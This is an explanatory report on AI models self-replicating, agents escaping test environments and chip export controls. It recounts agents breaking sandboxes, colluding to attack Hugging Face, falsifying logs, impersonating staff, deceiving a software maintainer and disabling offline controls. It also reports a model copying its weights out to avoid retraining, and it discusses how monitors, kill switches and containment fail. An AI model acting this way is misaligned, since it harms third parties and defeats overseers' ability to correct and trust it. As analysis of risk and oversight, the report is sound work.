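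The two Qwen models in the table copied themselves. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy launched the next attack without human help. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it.

The researchers had made the targets easy to attack. Each had one simple security flaw, no defences and a suitable chip, and stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them. The researchers also told the model where to find its target. They think finding vulnerable machines with suitable chips is probably the main obstacle in the real world, but they didn't test that.

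A second experiment used a more ordinary network. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, built around an open-weight model. The model ran on the infected machines, so no outside company could cut it off. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results of fifteen week-long trials on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Windows and Linux computers and smart devices. The worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines. It also used published warnings to exploit three flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

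This network was deliberately vulnerable too, and the worm wasn't designed to hide. But the trials suggest that a worm no longer needs its author to prepare an attack for every type of machine. They also show that a few infected machines with powerful chips can run the model for the others.

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published experiments with even cheaper hardware. TechRadar reports that the company ran a model with 25 billion weights on 15 linked Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the separate tasks in replication but could not reliably complete the whole process. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it on a simplified network with some security measures removed. Anthropic projected that small models would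 be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

The best small model did better in Palisade's tests than in Anthropic's, probably because Palisade's targets already had suitable chips and were easy to break into. GLM-5.2 has more than 20 times as many weights as the largest of Anthropic's small models, so it can't run on a handful of TV boxes. In these experiments, the models that could manage the whole process were too large for the hardware that is easiest to hijack. That gap will probably narrow, since small models have been catching up with older large ones.

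Nobody had independently verified Anthropic's results when ETV Bharat covered them in *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026). Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the technical work interesting but detected "vendor exaggeration", according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026).

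All these studies measure whether a model can replicate when someone tells it to or sets it up to do so, not whether it would try unprompted. AISI said it had no evidence of spontaneous attempts. But in an earlier experiment that Air and colleagues cite, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When the model was then given an opportunity to copy its weights out, it took the opportunity in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition. Whether a model would try unprompted would not matter if a malicious holder ordered it to replicate.

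### Amodei's forecast

Amodei made the strongest recent forecast in a September 2026 essay. He wrote that in 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*. A botnet is a network of hijacked devices under one controller. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and called the forecast a worry rather than an expectation.

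That would be far worse than any past cyberattack. The costliest was probably NotPetya, which did about $10 billion of damage in 2017, John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI told Transformer in the article *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*.

Amodei was reacting to the July incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) notes that Amodei gave few details about how a takeover would happen, and that OpenAI had turned off the agents' safety filters for the test. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who advises OpenAI, told the Associated Press that the attack showed negligence rather than an exceptionally capable AI.

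Many specialists doubt that anyone could take over the whole Internet. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told CBS News that the Internet's millions of routers come from different manufacturers and run different operating systems. "That diversity is a defense," he said, because an attacker has no central point from which to control the network.

This argument is strong against a worm that relies on one flaw, but weaker against a model that can work out a new attack for each target, as the one in the 33-machine trials did. However, those trials used vulnerable machines in a laboratory, which is very different from attacking millions of routers, some of whose owners would fight back.

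Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, told Sabin that an ordinary botnet costs little to run once its owner has hijacked the devices, while an AI swarm needs a model and a lot of compute. The supplier of a closed model can cut the swarm off, and an open-weight model needs someone to provide the hardware. Lee calls this dependence "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". Anthropic's TV boxes were partly an answer to such objections, but they used a model much weaker than the agents Amodei was worried about.

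Others think the size of the claim distracts from more likely disasters. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that an attack doesn't have to affect the whole Internet to be a disaster, and that he worries more about an industrial accident. Jack Nelson, head of security at the software company Ivanti, told Sabin that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause meaningful disruption.

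Amodei's forecast is hard to test because he didn't say what would count as taking over the Internet. If he meant controlling most networks at once, the published experiments don't come close to supporting a forecast of September 2027. They better support the narrower claim that someone could soon release a worm that runs its own model and is harder to remove than today's botnets.

### What would slow the copies down?

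The weights of Palisade's larger Qwen model were about 119 gigabytes, which takes a quarter of an hour to send at one gigabit per second and nearly three hours at 100 megabits per second. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes a security specialist who thinks transfers of this size would almost certainly expose a replicating model.

That should be true on a home or office network, but companies that work with AI move files like that every day. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the weights from a public website instead of sending them from the first machine. This option exists only for open-weight models, and the download looks like those made by thousands of legitimate users.

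Chips are a harder limit. Few publicly reachable servers have chips that can run a capable model, and the companies that own those chips have good reason to watch how customers use them. If rogue copies began to spread, owners would probably guard their chips more closely, making it harder for the copies to get more. Hijacked household devices are more plentiful. Anthropic based its estimates on Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak. If each copy of a small model ran on a group of 15 TV boxes, that many boxes could run about 130,000 copies. This is an upper limit, since boxes in different homes would have to exchange data over slow connections, and people would keep switching them off.

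Such copies would also reproduce slowly. Anthropic estimated that one could take days to reproduce, whereas Slammer, a very small conventional worm, infected most vulnerable machines in about ten minutes in 2003. The model in Palisade's tests needed only 30 to 60 minutes per copy because it had proper AI chips. Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report that Air and colleagues cite. If that applied to rogue copies, even a slow replicator would have time to spread.

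But the ten-day figure comes from attacks by people who often try hard to hide, and current agents are not very good at hiding. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that agents inside AI companies complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but do much worse when they must be stealthy or anticipate an opponent. TechRadar reports that Anthropic also sees a trade-off between stealth and speed that favours defenders, because faster copying produces more unusual traffic.

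A system that rents its hardware honestly is harder to spot, but it has to earn the money to pay for it. The chip that Qwen3.6-27B needs rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or about $9,000 to $18,000 a year, so a thousand copies would cost $9 million to $18 million a year. Each copy of Kimi K3 needs two servers, which together rent for about $35,000 a month, so a thousand copies would cost about $420 million a year. One copy of the weights can serve several agents at once, which lowers the cost per agent, but a large population of strong models would still need the income of a large business. It would also have to get paid without attracting the attention of banks and the police.

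The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a variant of the scenario *AI 2027*, describes about 100,000 rogue AI instances by November 2026, most of them trying to make money. Running that many separate copies would cost $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion a year at the prices for Qwen3.6-27B. No one appears to have discovered such a population. The scenario was one author's illustration, so its failure to come true on time is weak evidence about whether something similar could happen later.

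An AGI might get past these limits by persuading people to lend it hardware, running a profitable company, or redesigning itself to need less compute. The limits become less reliable as models get closer to AGI.

### Could anyone recall a system already at large?

A closed model that runs only on its developer's servers is the easiest to stop, although doing so may take more than one kill switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that strong systems run across many computers. Companies are therefore experimenting with several layers of defence to detect suspicious behaviour, halt agents and shut off the resources they need. These defences do not work on a copy running on someone else's hardware.

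Defenders can respond to an escaped copy by disconnecting infected machines, cancelling stolen passwords and fixing the flaws it uses. These are standard measures against any worm, and they would also have worked against the one in the 33-machine trials. These measures can keep R below 1 without removing every copy. People have lived with botnets since the early days of the Internet without getting rid of them. A few surviving copies of an AGI would be more dangerous, because they might improve or wait until defenders lost interest.

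If local measures failed, governments would have few options. Vermeer, a senior scientist at RAND, made a preliminary study of three that the United States could in theory carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect: shutting down the Internet, damaging electronics with electromagnetic pulses, and releasing specialised AI tools against the rogue system.

A government might try to shut down the Internet by interfering with the protocols that independent networks use to exchange traffic. 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI* reports that the number of cables and the network's built-in redundancy could make this practically impossible. This design also makes the Internet hard for an AI to take over.

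Even a successful shutdown of the Internet would not delete any copies of the AGI. Copies on machines with power could keep running and start spreading again when the network came back. Meanwhile, hospitals, banks and shops would lose services they depend on, and defenders would lose their quickest way to share information and distribute fixes. Disconnecting one region or a few data centres would cause much less disruption, but it would help only if the defenders knew where all the copies were.

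An electromagnetic pulse would do more permanent damage. A nuclear explosion high above the Earth can produce one, as an American test 250 miles above the Pacific did in 1962. To cover the world, a government would have to set off nuclear weapons over other countries, some of which might think they were under attack and retaliate. The pulses could also destroy the power grids and medical equipment people would need to survive, while leaving some well-shielded computers working. A government would probably choose this only if it believed the alternative was extinction.

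Specialised AI tools, if they worked, would do less damage. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, suggests that people may need to release their own agents onto the Internet as a kind of "white blood cells". These agents would need to enter other people's computers, often without permission, to clean them up, and they might break something or fall under an attacker's control. They would also have to keep up with the system they were hunting, which would be difficult if it were the most capable AI in existence.

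A government would have to know what it was dealing with before choosing any of these options. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played American national security leaders responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who or what was responsible, because other countries' responses would depend on it.

A false alarm in November 2026 showed how hard it can be to tell a rogue AI from ordinary computer faults. After computer failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation regulator, the Homeland Security Secretary said that a technology contact suspected a superintelligence, although he himself was 98 per cent certain the failures were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators traced them to unrelated technical problems. In a real emergency, officials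 might make the opposite mistake and lose days treating a rogue system's spread as a series of ordinary faults.

If the system were built on an open-weight model, even a perfect clean-up would be temporary, because thousands of people would still have the weights for legitimate reasons and any of them could start the system again.

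## What has happened when AI agents reached the Internet?

In 2021 OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-3 model, called WebGPT, to answer questions using a web browser. WebGPT could search, follow links and quote what it found, but couldn't fill in forms. Its developers thought GPT-3 was far from capable of doing harm through a browser, but warned that the risk would grow as models improved.

In March 2023 OpenAI introduced plugins, which let ChatGPT read current web pages and use services such as Expedia and Instacart. A week later the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, a free program that gave GPT-4 a goal, prompted it for the next step, carried out that step and repeated the process. People with paid access to GPT-4 could now run their own agents on the Internet.

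Within weeks of Auto-GPT's release, an anonymous user ran a version called ChaosGPT, with goals that included destroying humanity and becoming immortal. It searched for information about nuclear weapons, tried to recruit another AI agent, which refused, and posted threats on Twitter until Twitter suspended the account. It achieved nothing else. The episode shows how soon someone will try giving an agent such goals. ChaosGPT failed because the model was too weak, so its failure is little evidence of what a stronger model would do with the same goals.

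By May 2026 Anthropic was selling the agents Claude Code and Claude Cowork, and OpenAI had a programming agent, Codex, according to The Decoder's *Google and Meta race to build personal AI agents*. Google and Meta were testing agents to run people's errands, and the market was moving towards agents that work inside email, calendars and shopping sites.

More agents misbehave as more people use them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tracks reports of AI systems acting outside their rules or their operators' control. It counted 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, or about 340 in all, according to Hindustan Times. The previous peak was 10.5 a day in March. The count depends on what people notice and report, so some of the rise may reflect the attention AI incidents received that summer.

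The best-documented incidents happened while researchers were testing models. In some, an agent escaped an environment meant to be isolated. In others, someone connected the model to the Internet by mistake, or connected it deliberately and then found it doing things nobody had asked for.

### When isolation failed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each agent had to attack a piece of software and retrieve hidden text, called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox. A sandbox is a virtual computer, and these were supposed to be cut off from the Internet and from the other agents. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses for customers to see what the models could do without them.

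OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which may have no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They worked out how to leave messages for one another, and on 8 July some of them reached the Internet.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators work for two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, unpaid, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report.

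The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for other systems and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI. One agent copied part of a private dataset into a public one. The agents also used other people's accounts on four outside services.

They did this to find out how ExploitGym was scored. Many agents already had the flag for their task, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

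Many agents also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that stopped because it had no authority to attack a real company. Another agent then posted "GO", and the first took this as permission and continued. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop others from moving private data. Testing one agent alone would have missed much of this behaviour.

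Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. On 19 July, 11 days after its agents had reached the Internet, OpenAI received the alert that led it to the cause. By then, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

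OpenAI could have found out much sooner. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the Internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The repair incidentally deleted the agents' messages. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were online again the next day.

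OpenAI says its usual safeguards would have made a big difference. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, attacks on infrastructure became up to 100 times rarer or more. It also says its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI designed these tests after the breach, knowing what to look for, so the results probably overstate how well the safeguards would have worked.

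Monitoring also depends on logs that the system can't alter, as Babcock and colleagues recognised. In July the agents learned to make the log show a different command from the one they had run, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they checked. The falsifications were aimed at the scoring program, but they could also mislead a human investigator.

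Another failure occurred two months later despite the new precautions, though it was much smaller and caused no reported damage. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its Internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run and paused most other work in which its most capable models use tools.

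Agents may also have been using other people's websites for some time. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a Reuters report that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test. A moderator noticed in June and began deleting the messages, and the agents made backup pages, according to SiliconANGLE. The wiki suffered little harm, but the moderator had no way to switch the agents off. Volunteers have since found more sites like the wiki.

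The problem has also appeared outside American companies. Hindustan Times reports that in December 2025 researchers working with Alibaba's ROME agent described unauthorised attempts by the agent to mine cryptocurrency. Mining could help a self-copying system pay for hardware.

### When someone connected a model by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the Internet, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in three cases a model gained access to an outside organisation's real systems. The models had fictional targets and were supposed to be in a closed environment, but someone had configured it wrongly.

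The three models behaved quite differently once they were online:

- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data, and continued after recognising that the system was real, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*. Hindustan Times adds that it downloaded user data and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded in the hour it was available.
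- An internal research model got into accounts that had nothing to do with the test, then stopped when it concluded that they were real.

Mythos 5's reasoning first acknowledged that publishing the package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then concluded that they were simulated. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, quotes the company's account of this reasoning and points out that a model can reach the correct conclusion and still argue itself out of it. The mistake is easier to understand, but also harder to train away, because a model that has run mostly in simulations has some reason to expect another one.

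The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and Anthropic didn't notice it for about three months. Two of the three organisations had not detected anything when Anthropic contacted them. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information on an outside system after trying and failing to abort its task.

Anthropic blamed more than the configuration. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to security work.

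Google had a similar accident in May. Its Gemini model got into the websites of three real companies, which it treated as part of a test, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026). Google says the model stopped each time once it identified the mistake. Google considered the accident a case of "mistaken identity" and disclosed it only about four months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* approached the company.

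Google's head of security engineering said that the model had "acted appropriately". The model was right to stop, but by then it was already inside three companies' websites. In these accidents, the barrier around the model had failed before anyone knew it, and the harm depended on what the model did next. Gemini and Anthropic's research model stopped, while Opus 4.7 kept going. Someone who had trained the caution out of an open-weight model could not count on it to stop.

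One contractor, Irregular, ran the Google test and the tests in which Anthropic found its first three incidents. It has also been involved in similar incidents with models from Meta and OpenAI. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the name its engineers invented for a fictional company happened to match a real web address. According to The Record, an OpenAI model attacked a website that had the same name as the intended target. Irregular stresses that no model escaped from a sandbox in these incidents. They are therefore less impressive as hacking, but they are still just as worrying as examples of how an AGI might get online, because a wrong setting and an unlucky name were enough.

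### When the connection was deliberate

Britain's AISI deliberately gave its agents Internet access. In July it ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in all, to compare the networks. The agents could download tools from the Internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by one agent, so they were not independent.

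That agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the people who maintained the project, invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent files and messages directly to other people to try to get them or their AI assistants to run the contents.

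This went on from 25 to 28 July, when AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and ended all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases only an alert person prevented it.

The agents misbehaved partly because AISI had misconfigured some tasks, which led them to believe wrongly that they could not succeed within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI can't say when the agents understood that the people they were deceiving were real, and its evidence so far is mixed. It had never told the agents not to deceive people online, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction.

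In October, the AI safety company Trajectory Labs set out to study how agents respond to a hopeless task. It told about 40 agents to obtain the official answers to nonexistent problems, supposedly from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics test, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. Trajectory Labs says the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although Epoch AI has not confirmed this.

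On 20 October the agents began searching Epoch AI's real website for administrators' passwords and private test records. Epoch AI noticed, and set up a decoy and a "hotline" for the agents to write to its staff. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that they sent 36,411 requests to the decoy and 487 messages to the hotline in three hours. In some of the messages, the agents claimed to be Epoch AI employees. Trajectory Labs discovered what was happening when it read the agents' transcripts, and told Epoch AI the next morning.

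The two organisations agreed to continue on a copy of the website. On 23 October some of the agents recognised the copy and reached the real site again, and they did so again after Trajectory Labs added restrictions, so an experiment that began with a deliberate connection became another failure of isolation. Epoch AI agreed to let agents try the real site from 26 October. Trajectory Labs later moved some tests to an environment with no network. In all three completed runs there, agents switched off what they took to be the control that kept them offline. AndreyEx points out that the control was fake, so the agents had not overcome any real isolation.

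Trajectory Labs suspended its tests on 2 November, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* It has admitted that it should have asked Epoch AI's permission first and taken more precautions, according to Tom's Hardware France's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*. Nobody has reported any stolen data or lasting damage to the real website.

In the Trajectory Labs experiment, the built-in protections of Google's paid service were active throughout, and the task had nothing to do with hacking. This weakens the common objection that the models in the earlier cases misbehaved only because testers had turned off their safeguards. Ordinary customers seldom order an agent never to give up on something impossible, but they may well give it an impossible task unknowingly. The experiment doesn't show how often an agent would then go so far.

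### How long did it take anyone to notice?

None of the organisations involved appears to have reported that a copy of a model's weights left its developer's control. The other consequences varied.

| Incident | Who noticed | How soon | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face within five days of the break-in; OpenAI 11 days after its agents got online | Control of some servers; private code and data copied |
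| OpenAI's training run, September | OpenAI | Unclear | None reported |
| Agents on the German wiki, by June | A moderator | Unclear | Unwanted pages |
| Anthropic's first three incidents, from April | Anthropic, in old transcripts | Up to about three months | Company data reached and some deleted; malicious package on 15 systems |
| Google's Gemini in three companies, May | Unclear | Unclear | Unauthorised access; no further harm reported |
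| AISI's tests, July | AISI's security team | Up to three days | None found |
| Trajectory Labs' agents at Epoch AI, October | Epoch AI, then Trajectory Labs | Epoch AI the same day | None reported |

Epoch AI and Hugging Face noticed the attacks against them before the organisations running the agents did. Targets have a reason to look for intruders, and a laboratory with tens of thousands of runs in progress may not read any of them until later. But most targets are less watchful than an AI company; for example, two organisations did not notice Anthropic's models.

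Three months is far longer than the hour or less that a model with suitable hardware needed to make a working copy of itself in the replication experiments. None of the agents in the table is known to have tried to copy itself. If one had succeeded, the developer would often have learned of it far too late to catch the first copies.

### Would a few large holders be safe holders?

These incidents are evidence against the idea that an AGI would be safe as long as only a few capable organisations had one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the richest AI developers, and AISI is a government body set up to study the dangers of AI, yet each let an agent reach outsiders it was supposed to leave alone. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that, with current systems, the laboratories can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside a test.

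Anthropic's numbers show why a large holder is at risk even if it is careful. It had three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, someone who runs a few tests a year is very unlikely to have an incident, but a company that does a hundred thousand runs should expect about two. A large laboratory's yearly chance p of connecting an AGI combines the small chances from all its runs.

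Several of the largest developers also relied on the same contractor, so errors in its test environments affected all of them.

Large laboratories disclosed most of these incidents themselves. They run the most capable models, in tests that invite hacking, and they keep transcripts that somebody can check afterwards. A small company that runs an open-weight agent may keep no transcripts and would then have nothing to review. We therefore can't conclude from these incidents that large laboratories are more dangerous than other holders. The incidents show that p is above zero for the best-equipped holders, but not how much higher it is for everyone else. OpenAI expects open-source models to reach comparable abilities soon.

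As far as investigators can tell, the agents were pursuing test scores or the tasks they had been given, and did not set out to escape or to gain power for its own sake. This is mildly reassuring, but it also means that a system can attack a third party without hating people or having a malicious owner. Some of the agents at OpenAI also began to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group later, whether or not these helped with their own tasks. More capable agents that did the same would be harder to stop.

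In the known cases, people stopped the agents fairly easily once they knew what was going on. The models were running on servers that the developer or tester controlled, so ending the run ended the agent. In the Hugging Face attack, many of the agents had reached the end of their runs by the morning of 12 July, including all the main coordinators that the investigators identified, and the attack lost momentum. An AGI running on its own hardware would have no such time limit.

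Material that agents left behind remained usable after their runs ended. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found material from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator access. In AISI's tests, later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had created. A developer that shuts down a misbehaving agent therefore also has to search for anything a later agent could use.

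On 18 November OpenAI reported that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. Computer failures in the United States that month also caused alarm, but officials found no evidence that an AI was responsible.

There have probably been more cases than the known ones. Anthropic found its first three only because OpenAI's announcement led it to look, and the public heard about the Gemini case only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked Google. An agent that did less damage or hid its tracks better could easily have escaped notice, especially at an organisation that never checked.

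## Can limits on chips and computing power slow the spread?

Anyone with access to data, algorithms or trained weights can copy them, but anyone who wants another chip has to buy, rent or steal it. Governments that want to limit who builds powerful AI have therefore concentrated on compute.

### Why chips?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists four properties that make compute easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Large training runs are detectable because they take thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. Sellers can refuse to supply chips to a customer. Officials can count chips and the operations they perform. Finally, a few companies dominate the main steps of production; for example, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon.

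A government could use these properties to find out who is training large models, to steer chips towards some developers, or to enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues discuss options including an international register of AI chips, compulsory reports from cloud companies, and controls that would let a risky training run start only if several parties agreed. They disagree among themselves about which of these are desirable. They also warn that such controls could invade privacy and concentrate power, and that a specialised model can be dangerous even if it took little compute to train.

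Chip controls work best against a developer who has to train an AGI from scratch. Someone who downloads or steals the weights may need only a server or two to run them. Controls could still limit how many copies that person runs, but probably couldn't prevent them from running one.

### The controls in late 2026

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before an item or technology goes to foreigners. The United States has applied them to advanced AI chips since October 2022, mainly to hold back China.

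In December 2025 President Trump partly reversed this policy by letting approved Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200, a chip two generations behind the company's best. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, a third party had to test the chips in the United States, and the chips faced a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through the country. The US government approved ten buyers.

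Beijing then restricted imports because it wanted its companies to use Chinese processors. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland. In November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them and related products there in one quarter. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" from Chinese buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

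Smuggling is another way around limits on chips. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Senate has since passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks that had each handled deals worth more than $100 million.

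Three stricter measures were close to becoming law in early December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. The Match Act would restrict the sale of chipmaking tools. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check that advanced chips sent abroad have not been diverted.

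One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key so that no other machine can answer for it. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 4 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. If the chip is offline and can't reply, officials would know that it might be missing, but not where it was.

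The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), and Nvidia did not comment. Around the end of November, Nvidia announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its tracking software, so the claim that tracking is infeasible now looks weak.

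The Chip Security Act might still achieve little. Officials could choose inspections instead of timed signals, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the version a House committee passed in March only requires inspections to be "periodic". A company that knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and officials could address it by making inspections unannounced.

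### Checking who rents the chips

A Chinese company that can't import chips can rent them in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, used to advise that renting out computing capacity was outside its rules, because nothing was shipped to the customer. On 19 November 2026 it closed much of this gap.

Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Russia, Iran or certain other countries. The data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers later. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says BIS expects exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers, and to treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.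 The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says data centres already serving restricted customers have 90 days to get a licence.

It's unclear whether the rule would survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power.

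The threshold is also quite high. It equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 per cent of their peak speed, that many chips perform about 9.4 × 10^24 operations in a year, close to what Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. The same number of H200s would fill 93 servers, each able to run GLM-5.3. A company might also rent just under the limit from several data centres, as long as the centres were not linked. This would make one large training run difficult, but it would not stop the company from running thousands of separate agents.

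These checks ask who owns the customer. They wouldn't stop a reckless developer in Canada or a criminal with a respectable front company.

### Have the controls worked?

Limits on chips have left China with far less compute than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The immediate bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until 2030, even if memory becomes less scarce.

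Another estimate, reported by TrendForce, is that even if Huawei makes five times as many AI chips in 2027 as in 2025, their total computing power will fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent. SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about China's factories and thinks they will be able to make enough processors for a large domestic market. Both views could be right, because China could have enough processors but too little memory to make them useful for AI.

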